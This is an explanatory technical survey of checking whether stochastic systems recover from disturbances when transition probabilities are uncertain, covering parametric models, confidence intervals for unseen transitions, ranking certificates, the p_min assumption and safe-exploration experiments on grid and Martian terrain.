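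Their program also accepts parameters that can only be 0 or 1. An analyst could use one to represent a transition that may not exist, such as a repair that depends on whether a supplier is still in business. The same parameter could control every repair that needs that supplier. Heck and colleagues tested a power-management model with 16 such parameters and two ordinary ones. Checking all 65,536 combinations separately took 699 seconds, whereas their method used 128 pieces and took 0.62 seconds.

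### Protocols that must recover from any state

Parametric models are well suited to self-stabilising network protocols. In Herman's protocol, an odd number of identical computers form a ring. Each stores one bit and can read the bit of the computer before it. If the two bits are equal, the computer holds a token and sets its own bit to 0 with probability *p* and to 1 otherwise. If they differ, it copies its predecessor's bit. The configuration is legitimate when exactly one computer holds a token.

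With three computers, the only faulty configurations are 000 and 111, in which all three hold tokens and toss coins. The tosses give three equal bits again with probability *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³, so the ring recovers at each step with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). Eventual recovery is therefore certain for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. At *p* = 0 or *p* = 1, all three computers set the same bit forever and the recovery probability is 0.

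The value of *p* still determines how long recovery takes. The average from a faulty configuration is 1/[3*p*(1 − *p*)] steps, which is 1.3 steps for a fair coin, 3.7 for *p* = 0.1 and 34 for *p* = 0.01. A fair coin is best for small rings, but a biased coin is faster for larger ones. A program can find the best bias for a larger ring by using parameter lifting to bound the average recovery time in each piece of the region. It discards any piece whose lower bound is worse than a time it has already found, and splits the rest.

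The transition probabilities in these protocols can rise and then fall as *p* increases, as 3*p*(1 − *p*) does, so their extreme values may not occur at the ends of a region. Heck and colleagues report that earlier work on distributed protocols solved this problem by first splitting the region into pieces within which each probability only rises or only falls.

Some designs add a second random element called a speed reducer, which can put a computer in a slow mode where it keeps its token instead of passing it on. When two tokens meet, both disappear, so slowing some tokens can help others catch up. The probabilities of entering and leaving the slow mode are two further parameters. Speed reducers shorten the average recovery time of Herman's protocol when these probabilities have suitable values, but they did not help Dijkstra's deterministic protocol in rings of three and five computers.

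For some of these models, solving the polynomial inequalities directly works better than parameter lifting. Jansen and colleagues describe a test on Herman's protocol with five computers, a model with 33 states and one parameter, in which values of *p* were sorted by whether they met a threshold of 5. Parameter lifting classified 64% of the values within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of the hour. Programs that solve the inequalities directly classified at least 99% within 15 seconds. Every computer uses the same coin, so *p* appears throughout the model, and giving each state its own copy probably loses too much precision.

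### Which probability to measure next

If the region is too wide for the system to pass, engineers can narrow it by measuring the parameters more accurately, and derivatives of the recovery probability can again help them choose which parameter to measure first. For a shared parameter, the derivative is the sum of its effects at all the transitions where it occurs. In the cliff example, a small increase in *p* helps the robot at D₁, which contributes *p* to the derivative, and harms it at D₂, which contributes −(1 − *p*), for a total of 2*p* − 1. The effects cancel at *p* = 0.5, while at *p* = 0.9 an increase of 0.01 in *p* raises the recovery probability by about 0.008.

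*Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute such derivatives for large models. Differentiating the linear equations for a chain's value gives new equations with the same coefficients, so each parameter requires solving one more linear system. When there are thousands of parameters, a linear program can find those with the largest derivatives without computing the rest. On a chain with 1.28 million states and 1,000 parameters, finding the largest derivative took 26 minutes, while computing all of them would have taken about ten hours.

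However, the parameter with the largest derivative may already be well known. In an example from Badings and colleagues, a vehicle delivers a package across five types of terrain and slips with an unknown probability on each. They used test runs to build intervals for these probabilities and calculated an upper bound on the average travel time. They differentiated this bound with respect to the number of tests to estimate how much one more test would lower it.

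| Terrain | Tests so far | Estimated slip probability | Derivative of travel time by slip probability | Derivative of upper bound by number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Travel time is most sensitive to slipping on terrain 4, but the engineers should test terrain 1 next, since they have only 12 results for it. The true slip probability on terrain 1 is 0.25, half the estimate. Testing terrain 3 would not help because the route never crosses it.

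Badings and colleagues then used these derivatives to guide repeated testing in two simulated systems, a grid with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters. In both, the upper bound approached the true value faster than when they tested all parameters equally or always tested the one with the widest interval. Using the derivatives also worked better than a rule that multiplied each interval's width by how often the system was likely to use that probability.

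Like Su and Rosenblum's condition numbers, these derivatives assume a fixed graph, so they cannot identify a transition that the model omits. In the naive model of the disturbed system, the estimated benefit of another test is zero. An engineer who relied on these derivatives would stop observing D after 1,000 steps, although further steps from D might reveal the transition to L.

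## What samples can show about a transition never observed

If observers keep watching D, they will either see a loss or gain stronger evidence that losses are rare. If they see no loss, the upper bound of 0.003 on *l* will fall but never reach zero. So no record, however long, can show that recovery from D is certain unless the analyst already knows something else about the system. Researchers have identified several kinds of extra knowledge that are enough.

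### Turning counts into intervals

A method for turning counts into intervals should give intervals that contain the true probability at least, say, 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. Using the usual standard error fails this test, since it was zero for *l*.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe interval. For *n* steps and a permitted error probability *d*, it extends the estimate in both directions by

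√(ln(2/*d*) / (2*n*)).

With 1,000 steps and *d* = 0.05, the margin is 0.043, so *r* lies between 0.057 and 0.143, and *l* lies between 0 and 0.043. The margin depends only on *n* and *d*, so a transition that never occurred has the same margin as one that occurred half the time.

The Clopper-Pearson method also uses the count. The upper end of its interval is the probability at which a count no higher than the observed one would have a chance of *d*/2, and the lower end is the probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have that chance. For the same record, the method gives intervals of 0.082 to 0.120 for *r* and 0 to 0.0037 for *l*.

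Here, the worst-case recovery probability is 0.57 with Hoeffding's intervals and 0.957 with Clopper-Pearson's. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, found that verification programs mostly used Hoeffding's inequality. They recommend either Clopper-Pearson, which gives narrower intervals for probabilities near 0 or 1, or a corrected version of the Wilson interval, which does better near 1/2. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also uses Clopper-Pearson intervals because they are typically tighter than Hoeffding's.

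### Dividing the permitted error

The worst case of 0.957 relies on a lower bound for *r* and an upper bound for *l*. Each bound is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 5%. This addition, called the union bound, works even if the errors are related.

Analysts usually divide the permitted error equally among all the transitions. D has three, so each interval gets a third of the 5%. The bounds become 0.0785 for *r* and 0.0048 for *l*, and the worst case falls to 0.943. On the same data, the system now fails a threshold of 0.95 that it passed before, because part of the permitted error went to four bounds that don't affect the answer.

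Meggendorfer and colleagues apply this idea to whole models. If a state has only two next states, the interval for one transition determines the interval for the other. A program can also skip any transition whose exact probability cannot affect the result, and it can sometimes estimate a chain of transitions as a single one. On nine benchmark problems, these changes and the better intervals together required from half to less than a hundredth as many samples as the older method for the same precision. For a protocol in which a device picks a network address, the number of samples fell from 8,880 to 112.

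Large models need relatively little extra data. If an analyst divides the 5% chance of error equally among 10,000 transitions, the upper bound for a transition that never occurred in 1,000 steps rises from 0.003 to 0.012.

### A count of zero

The bound of 0.003 has a short derivation. If the true loss probability is *l*, the chance of seeing no loss in *n* steps is (1 − *l*)^*n*. Values of *l* that make this chance smaller than *d* are implausible, so the upper bound is the value at which the two are equal:

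*l* = 1 − *d*^(1/*n*), or about ln(1/*d*)/*n*.

For *d* = 0.05 the logarithm is very close to 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. (The Clopper-Pearson interval went up to 0.0037 because half of its permitted error is assigned to the lower end, which can't be wrong when it is zero.) With *r* fixed at 0.1, longer records without a loss give the following results.

| Steps without a loss | Upper bound on *l* | Worst-case recovery probability | Worst case for 100 disturbances |
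|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.971 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.997 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.9997 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.99997 | 0.997 |

A user with a threshold can therefore collect enough data to meet it, provided that no loss occurs. A user who needs certainty can't.

The same bound covers outcomes nobody has thought of, if the analyst decides in advance to count "anything other than returning or staying" as one outcome. It does not hold if the analyst looks at the record first and then counts all the outcomes missing from it as one. For example, if a state has 10,000 equally likely next states, then after 1,000 steps from that state at least 9,000 of them have not occurred, and their total probability is at least 0.9.

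### Checking the data more than once

Engineers often compute a confidence interval, find it too wide, collect more data and compute another. This breaks the confidence guarantee because two intervals, one computed after 100 steps and one after 200, give two chances to be wrong. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that recomputing standard intervals indefinitely, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson's, can make it certain that at least one will miss the true value. They found this mistake in most earlier work on verifying MDPs from samples.

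Their remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − *d*. One way to build it is to compare two forecasts of the data for each candidate value of *l*, one that always uses the candidate value and one that adapts to the data seen so far. If the candidate is the true value, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the adaptive forecast will ever give the data 20 times as much probability as the other forecast does. The program discards every candidate for which this has happened. After 1,000 steps without a loss, one version of this test leaves values of *l* up to 0.0099, about three times the bound for a single check. To allow for repeated checks, Kueffner and colleagues needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art.

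An observer who has never seen a loss and only wants an upper bound on *l* does not need the wider interval. The claim that *l* is at most 3/*n* is false only when *n* exceeds 3/*l*, and the chance of drawing that many samples without a loss is about 5%, however often the observer checks.

### Why no sample size is enough for every system

In the two-trap example that Alur and colleagues discuss, an agent could not fix the number of trials in advance without a lower bound on the small probability. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved a general theorem about this kind of difficulty. They consider the usual guarantee in learning theory, known as "probably approximately correct". For any tolerance and any error probability *d*, the agent's policy must be within the tolerance of the best one with probability at least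 1 − *d*, after a number of samples that depends only on the tolerance, *d*, the requirement and the size of the model.

Their simplest example works like a machine with two buttons. One repairs it and the other wrecks it, but each press has an effect only with probability *p*. The agent doesn't know which button is which. If nothing happens in *N* presses, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, it can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. Keeping the total error below *d* therefore takes at least

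*N* = log(2*d*) / log(1 − *p*)

presses. For *d* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.001, that is about 2,300. The number grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, and the agent does not know *p*.

Yang and colleagues show that the same problem affects every requirement in linear temporal logic that cannot be settled within a fixed number of steps. For any such requirement, some behaviour would satisfy or violate it if repeated forever, but the outcome could still change after any finite number of repetitions. For example, staying in D forever violates "the system eventually returns", but a system that has stayed there for a million steps may still return on the next. Given such a behaviour, they can rebuild the two-button example. Requirements with a fixed deadline are learnable, which fits the finding that deadlines remove the jump in the recovery probability.

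### Proving certain recovery with a score

An engineer may already have a policy and want only a proof that it works. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* whether samples can provide one. The proof they study is a *ranking certificate*, or ranking supermartingale, which gives every state a score of zero or more. From every state outside the target set, the expected score after one step must be lower than the current score by at least a fixed positive amount.

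Suppose N and D are the only states, *r* is 0.1, and the states have scores of 0 and 10 respectively. After one step from D, the average score is 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9, a fall of 1. A score that keeps falling by 1 on average cannot stay above zero forever, so the system must return to N, in at most 10 steps on average. In general, the average recovery time is at most the starting score divided by the guaranteed average fall per step.

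If L is also on the list of states, no certificate exists, because L leads only to itself and its score cannot fall. Akshay and colleagues prove that in a finite model, a ranking certificate exists exactly when recovery is certain from every state. The average recovery time is then a valid score, since it falls by exactly 1 at each step.

Their counterexample has three states. From the start, the system may go straight to the target or enter a waiting state, which it leaves for the target with probability *e* per step. Recovery is certain for any positive *e*. But until someone sees the system leave the waiting state, the record fits a system that is trapped there equally well, and the trapped system has no certificate. If the system always enters the waiting state, a learner that must succeed with probability at least 1 − *d* needs at least

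log(*d*) / log(1 − *e*)

samples. This is the formula for a count of zero, solved for the number of steps. For *d* = 0.05, it gives about 3,000 samples if *e* is 0.001 and about 3 million if *e* is 0.000001. Since *e* may be smaller still, no number of samples based only on *d* and the size of the model is enough. An engineer who receives a finished certificate and only has to check it faces the same obstacle.

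The learner can wait until it sees the missing transition, and the theorem does not rule this out. If the list of states is complete and observers have seen a route back from every state on it, recovery is certain without any statistics. Unseen transitions cannot change this, because they lead only to other states with a route back. But if some state has no observed route back, the learner cannot tell whether the transition it is waiting for is rare or does not exist. If the state really has no route back, as with L, the learner must instead find out whether the system can enter it, which requires waiting for a transition that nobody wants to happen.

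### A known minimum probability

Both problems disappear if the analyst knows a positive lower bound, p_min, on the nonzero transition probabilities. After 1,000 steps without a loss, *l* is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence. If p_min is 0.01, *l* is either zero or at least 0.01, so at that confidence it is zero.

If every possible transition has probability at least p_min, the chance of missing a given one in *n* samples is at most (1 − p_min)^*n*. To keep that chance at or below *d*, the analyst needs at least ln(*d*)/ln(1 − p_min) samples. With p_min = 0.01, 688 samples leave at most a 0.001 chance of missing a given transition.

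*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses this to decide when to stop a simulation. In its example, a run has been moving back and forth between two states. The probability of reaching the target from the start is 0.5 if there is no way out of those states, and 1 if there is a rare exit to the target. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each of the two states are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that there is no exit.

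Observing every possible transition in a model takes only moderately more data. For a chain with ten states and p_min = 0.01, about 1,150 samples from each state are enough to do so with probability 0.999. A lemma in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) requires about 36,800 samples from each state in the same case, but it also guarantees that every estimated probability is at least three quarters of its true value.

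### Knowing how many outcomes there are

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, compared p_min with stronger knowledge, the number of possible next states for each state and action. If engineers know that D has exactly two next states and have seen both, *l* is zero, and no confidence level is involved. If they know there are three, they know one is still missing, even if they don't know which state it is.

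Ashok and colleagues ran their program for 30 minutes on 16 models, once given only p_min and once given the number of next states as well. The program returns a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, and the table gives the gap between them for five of the models. A gap of 1 means that the bounds are 0 and 1, so the run gave no information about the probability.

| Model | Gap with p_min alone | Gap with the number of next states as well |
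|---|---|---|
| pacman | 0.0086 | 0.0006 |
| zeroconf | 0.059 | 0.0001 |
| consensus | 0.17 | 0.009 |
| wlan | 0.87 | 0 |
| philosophers | 1 | 0 |

The gap was below 0.1 for all 16 models when the program used the number of next states, but with p_min alone it was below 0.1 for only six and stayed at 1 for five. Part of the improvement comes because the program no longer has to allow for leftover probability going to an unknown next state that is as bad as possible. Even with p_min alone, the results were a large advance over an earlier algorithm that used p_min, which would have needed about 10^338 steps on the consensus model before its first update.

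Engineers can sometimes count the possible outcomes from a system's design. For example, a valve that is either open or closed has two. The outcomes for a robot on rough ground are harder to count, and the count will be wrong if there is an outcome nobody has imagined.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a third kind of knowledge, the recurrence time. This is the number of steps after which a run has very probably settled into a group of states that it can never leave and has visited each of them twice. Someone who knows this time can learn from runs of that length. But engineers who have watched a system settle within an hour do not know that it has settled permanently, because a rare exit would make the true recurrence time much longer. The paper also derives an upper limit on the recurrence time from p_min, but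 this limit grows exponentially with the number of states. For three states, p_min = 0.01 and a 5% chance of not having settled, the limit is about 22 million steps.

### Where p_min comes from and what happens if it is wrong

Daca and colleagues call p_min a light assumption in many realistic cases. Chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and the smallest probability in a model written in PRISM's language can be read from its source code. In both examples, somebody has already written down the system's possible events. A simulator's code determines its p_min, but the physical system it imitates may have a smaller minimum or no known minimum.

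One way to judge a proposed p_min is to convert it into a waiting time. If each step lasts a minute, a p_min of 0.01 means that any event possible in D would take, on average, at most 100 minutes spent there to occur. Few engineers would say this about equipment failures. A failure that occurs once per year of operation has a probability of about 0.000002 per step. Ruling it out with 95% confidence takes about three years in D without a failure, or about seven years with 99.9% confidence.

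Observers cannot get p_min from the record alone. The rarest transition they have seen from D is the return to N, with a frequency of 0.1, and using 0.1 as the minimum would assume that nothing rarer exists. Merging states can also lower the minimum. In the earlier example of mild and severe disturbances, the smallest probability in the detailed model is 0.01, for a loss from a severe disturbance. Only 1% of the steps came from severe disturbances, so the average loss probability in the merged state is 0.0001.

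If p_min is too high, the stated confidence is wrong. For example, if the analyst assumes 0.01 but *l* is really 0.001, the chance of having missed the loss after 688 steps is 50%, not 0.1%. Missing it matters little for a single recovery from D, but can be serious if *r* is also small or if disturbances recur. Choosing p_min too low is safe and only requires more data. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the number of samples from 688 to about 69,000.

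*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that guesses the minimum transition probability, so the operator doesn't have to choose one. It assumes a minimum of 1/2 in the first stage, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, while also reducing the permitted error. Once the guess is below the true minimum, each stage's guarantee is valid, and the algorithm eventually settles on optimal policies with probability 1. But the algorithm can't detect when the guess is low enough. An operator who stops after stage 10 and relies on the result is assuming that no possible transition has a probability below about 0.001.

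### Carrying a certificate over to the real system

Even if the analyst knows which transitions exist, the estimated probabilities will be slightly off. A certificate calculated from the estimates might therefore fail in the real system. Akshay and colleagues give a condition under which it does not. Let *B* be the highest score in the certificate, let *c* be the guaranteed average fall in the learned model, and let *t* be the sum of all the absolute differences between the learned and the true probabilities. The certificate is valid for the true system if

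*t* < *c*/*B*.

Changing the probabilities by a total of *t* can raise the average next score by at most *B* · *t*, so the score still falls by at least *c* − *B* · *t* on average.

In the model with only N and D, the highest score is 10 and the fall is 1, so *t* must be below 0.1. The record puts *r* between 0.082 and 0.120. An error in *r* causes an equal error in the probability of staying, so *t* is at most about 0.041 and the certificate carries over. However, the theorem requires both models to have the same states, so it does not cover a real system with a lost state that the modellers omitted.

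The analyst cannot check the condition before collecting data, because *B* depends on the model that the data will produce. Akshay and colleagues use p_min to limit it in advance. Let *m* be the number of steps on the shortest route to the target from the state that is furthest away. The system follows such a route with probability at least p_min^*m*, so the average recovery time is at most *m*/p_min^*m*. The learned probabilities may be somewhat too low, and to allow for this the theorem uses half of p_min. The certificate then carries over if

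*t* < (p_min/2)^*m* / *m*.

| Steps to the target | Permitted total error for p_min = 0.1 | Permitted total error for p_min = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
| 3 | 0.00004 | 0.00000004 |
| 5 | 0.00000006 | 0.0000000000006 |

Halving an estimation error takes about four times as many samples. For p_min = 0.01, going from one step to two therefore multiplies the data needed by about 160,000. The learner also does not know *m*, which depends on which transitions exist, and the only safe substitute is the number of states minus 1. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the number of samples must grow exponentially. In their tests, the certificates stayed valid even where the condition failed.

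An analyst who needs only some valid certificate, and can run tests from every state, can avoid most of this sampling. The analyst looks for one observed step towards the target from each state and gives it a lower bound of p_min, without estimating the probabilities. The remaining probability may be distributed over the listed states in any way. The longest average recovery time under these bounds is finite, and it is a valid score for every system within them, including the true one. For ten states and p_min = 0.01, about 920 samples from each state are enough to see all the necessary steps with probability 0.999. The scores can be up to 50 billion steps if the target is five steps away, so they are useless as forecasts of the recovery time, but they still prove that recovery is certain as long as p_min is right and the list of states is complete.

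## Simulation experiments where the true probabilities are known

A certificate can be valid even if its bound on the average recovery time is 50 billion steps. On a real system, the true probabilities are unknown, so nobody can tell how far the bound is from the true average. In a simulation, researchers choose the probabilities, so they can calculate the true average and compare it with the bound.

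*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) is an early paper that directly addresses recoverability when transition probabilities are uncertain. Its explorer moves through unknown terrain and must avoid places from which it cannot get home.

### Exploring with a way home

Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption is unrealistic because, for example, a robot helicopter can't recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel also thought that requiring a guaranteed return was too strict, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. They instead require that the agent can return with a chosen probability, which they call the safety level.

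The explorer leaves its home state under an outbound policy. At a random moment the operator recalls it, perhaps because fuel is low, and it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at level *q* if some return policy brings the explorer home with probability at least *q*. This probability averages over the recall time, the outcomes of the moves, and a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the possible models.

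The probability of return is averaged over the belief, whereas the interval models assume the worst case. If the belief gives a 1% probability to a model in which the explorer is sure to get lost, that model lowers the probability of return by at most 0.01. In a worst-case analysis that allowed the same model, the probability of return would be zero.

### Simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three definitions that look more natural than theirs.

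One approach is to forbid a fixed set of unsafe states or actions. In one example, however, a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and a policy that is certain to end in a trap begin with the same action and pass through the same state, so forbidding that action or state would rule out the safe policy too. Safety also depends on how often the explorer takes a risk. If an action wrecks the explorer with probability 0.1, taking it twice is acceptable at level 0.8 because the explorer survives with probability 0.81, but taking it three times is not, because the survival probability falls to 0.73.

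The definition of recoverability must require one return policy that works across the belief, because every model can contain a way home without the explorer knowing which way to take. Suppose there are two roads back, and in each of two equally likely models a different one is open. If the explorer cannot turn round after a wrong choice, it gets home with probability 0.5.

Averaging the possible models and checking only the result can overstate the probability of recovery. In the broken part example, the engineers do not know whether anyone still makes a replacement. If they think *r* is equally likely to be 0.12 or 0, then *r* is 0.06 in the average model, and the system is certain to recover eventually. But under their belief, the probability of recovery is only 0.5, because the system never recovers if nobody makes the part.

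Moldovan and Abbeel's own definition avoids these mistakes but is hard to compute with, because deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof reduces the logic problem 3-SAT to the problem of returning home. Each clause becomes a column of three states, one for each variable in the clause, and the explorer can leave a state only if its variable has the truth value that satisfies the clause. The explorer must cross every column to get home. Some route has a positive chance of success exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies all the clauses. As with parametric models, the difficulty comes from unknown quantities that several transitions share.

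### A penalty for uncertainty

To get a problem they can solve, Moldovan and Abbeel use the average model after all, but subtract a penalty at each step for uncertainty about the next state. Let *P* be the probability of a next state in one of the possible models and *p* its probability in the average model. The penalty for an action is

the sum over next states of the average of min(0, *P* − *p*),

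where the average is over the belief. This number is never positive. Its size is the average total variation distance between the possible models and the average one. The theorem says that the true probability of return under the belief is at least the probability in the average model plus all the penalties the explorer expects to collect on the way.

The proof first makes the average model's answer exact by adding, at each step, the average of (*P* − *p*) · *h*, summed over next states. Here *h* is the probability of recovery from the next state in the model that *P* belongs to. Since *h* is between 0 and 1, each term is at least min(0, *P* − *p*). Replacing each term with this lower bound can only lower the result, and it removes *h*, the part that is hard to compute.

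The theorem printed in the conference proceedings has "max" where the bound needs "min". The algorithm in the same paper and the theorem in the longer online version both have "min". The example of the broken part shows the difference. In both possible models, the probability of return differs from the average by 0.06, so the penalty is −0.06 per step. The average model takes 16.7 steps to recover, which makes the total penalty −1 and the lower bound 0. This bound is valid, since the true value is 0.5, but it is useless. With "max", the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.06 per step and the lower bound becomes 2, which is impossible for a probability.

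The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Find the return policy that does best in the average model with penalties. This gives a lower bound on the probability of return from each state.
2. Find the outbound policy that promises to reveal the most, among those for which the bound at the time of recall, less the penalties on the way out, is at least *q*.
3. Take one action, observe the surroundings, update the belief and start again.

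Linear programming can solve the first two steps efficiently. The drawback is that the explorer may avoid places that are actually safe enough.

### Grid worlds and Martian terrain

In the first experiments, the explorer moves on a grid whose squares have heights from 1 to 5, and its belief gives each height equal probability. It can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the surrounding squares. A careless explorer soon walks down into a pit.

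One of these grids shows how conservative the penalty is. The explorer can move east to a place with much to discover, but its way back crosses a square it has not seen. One of that square's five possible heights would block the path, so the true probability of return is 0.8. The algorithm makes the move only if the required probability of return is 0.6 or lower. It therefore estimates the risk of getting stuck at 0.4, twice the true risk.

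The factor of two comes from the penalty. For a move that is possible with probability 0.8, the penalty is 2 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.32. In the average model a failed attempt leaves the explorer where it was, free to try again, so the bound *v* satisfies

*v* = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2 · *v*,

which gives *v* = 0.6. Without the penalty, *v* would be 1, because in the average model the explorer can keep trying until the path opens. The exact correction is only 0.16, and it comes entirely from the case in which the path is blocked. The other 0.16 charges the explorer for uncertainty in the case where the path is open and nothing can go wrong.

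Moldovan and Abbeel generated random grids ranging in size from 10 by 10 (1,000 grids) to 40 by 40 (20 grids). They found that adding the safety constraint increased the share of squares explored, since an explorer that gets stuck early can't explore any further.

The result was the same on a simulated 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with heights from satellite measurements. The explorer was a simulated rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It had 15,000 steps and was scored by how much it reduced entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the heights.

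| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The explorer with no constraint soon got stuck in a crater. An explorer that used the average model to check that it could return, without penalties, did as badly even with a required level of 0.98. So the mistake in the third counterexample also matters on real terrain.

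The table is weaker evidence about the levels. An explorer at level 0.70 accepts a sizeable risk, and although it did well on this map, a single map cannot show how often it would. The level also does not limit the risk over the whole mission, because the algorithm treats the explorer's current position as the new home at every step. If each of 100 steps took its full permitted risk of 2%, the explorer would get through all of them with probability 0.13. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) avoids this by fixing a total risk for the mission and dividing it among the steps. For a total of 2% over 15,000 steps, each step may add a risk of about one in a million.

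Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, used a finer map of a smaller area, 120 by 70 metres, at the same coordinates. Their algorithm predicts unseen heights from nearby ones. It enters a square only if it predicts with high confidence that the slopes are safe and that it can get back to squares already classified as safe. It covered more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. The researchers set the confidence margins narrower than their theorem requires, so the run tests the method but not the guarantee.

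Two of the explorers used for comparison failed. One applied the limit on slopes but did not require a way back, and it soon reached a place with no safe way on. The other required a way back but ignored the slopes. Its movement model treated Mars as flat, so the calculation showed a way back from everywhere, and it drove over the edge of the crater. The reliability of a return requirement therefore depends on the model used to check it.

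### A certificate tested on seven models

Akshay and colleagues used simulation to test their condition for transferring a certificate from a learned model to the real system. Their scores are average recovery times, so the guaranteed fall in score per step is 1 − *B* · *t*, where *t* is the total error in the probabilities and *B* is the longest average recovery time in the learned model. The condition holds only if this fall is positive.

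The experiments used seven models as the learned ones, calculated each certificate, and then changed the probabilities slightly to make a "true" model. Because both models are known, the experiments could calculate exactly how much the score falls in the true one. The certificate is valid if the smallest fall over all states is positive.

| Model | Total error *t* | Longest recovery time *B* | Fall guaranteed by the theorem | Smallest actual fall |
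|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| Cycle, one forward probability 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Model without loops between states | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Grid of 3 by 3 squares | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Chain of six states | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
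| Large model with 100 states | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The certificate stayed valid in all seven cases, although the condition failed in three of them. In the cycle where every forward probability is 0.01, the theorem allows for the average next score to rise by up to 3.3, but the largest actual rise was 0.5. In the 100-state model, it allows for a rise of up to about 107, roughly 2,500 times the actual rise.

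A single rare transition can cause this. If every route home from some state passes through a transition with probability 0.0001, the system waits 10,000 steps for it on average, so *B* is at least 10,000. The theorem then multiplies the errors in every state by *B*, even where they do little harm. It also adds the errors across all states, although the fall in each state depends only on that state's own probabilities. Finally, it counts twice any probability that moves from one next state to another, once where it leaves and once where it arrives.

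An analyst who has an interval for each probability can avoid this. For each state, nature's sorting procedure finds the probabilities within the intervals that maximize the average next score. If that average is still below the current score in every state, the certificate is valid for every model within the intervals. This check takes one sort per state.

However, the experiment makes the condition look more conservative than it is. Each benchmark had one perturbed model, and in each of these the system could still get home from every state, since otherwise no certificate could have been valid. The dangerous errors are those that remove the way home. In the model with only N and D, the condition permits a total error below 0.1, while the certificate stays valid however far *r* is reduced, as long as it remains above zero. At zero the certificate fails completely, and the total error is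 0.2, only twice the permitted amount. In the 100-state model, a total error of 0.010 would be enough to delete any transition with a probability of up to 0.005. If the perturbation had removed the only way home from some state, the same table would have shown an invalid certificate that the condition had correctly rejected.

### Learners that run out of samples

Yang and colleagues used simulations to illustrate their theorem that no fixed number of samples is enough for every system. They ran 15 learning algorithms on the machine with two buttons and varied both the probability *p* that a press has any effect, from 0.1 to 0.001, and the number of samples, from 10 to 100,000. A run counted as a success if the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best one.

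For each value of *p*, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples increased, but the rise took more samples when *p* was smaller. By the paper's formula, any algorithm needs at least 15 samples to succeed 90% of the time when *p* is 0.1, and about 1,600 when *p* is 0.001. The algorithms showed the same pattern in a second environment, a grid with traps.

The theorem already covers every possible algorithm, so the experiment adds little to the case for it.

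### Looking for the way back before acting

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) uses reversibility to test whether a state is safe, so nobody has to define what counts as unsafe. It assumes that an unsafe state can never be left, which means that any state with a way back to a known safe state must also be safe. Before taking an action, the program simulates it, then searches the simulator for a sequence of actions that leads back to the previous state, or close to it. If the search fails, the program rejects the action and tries another.

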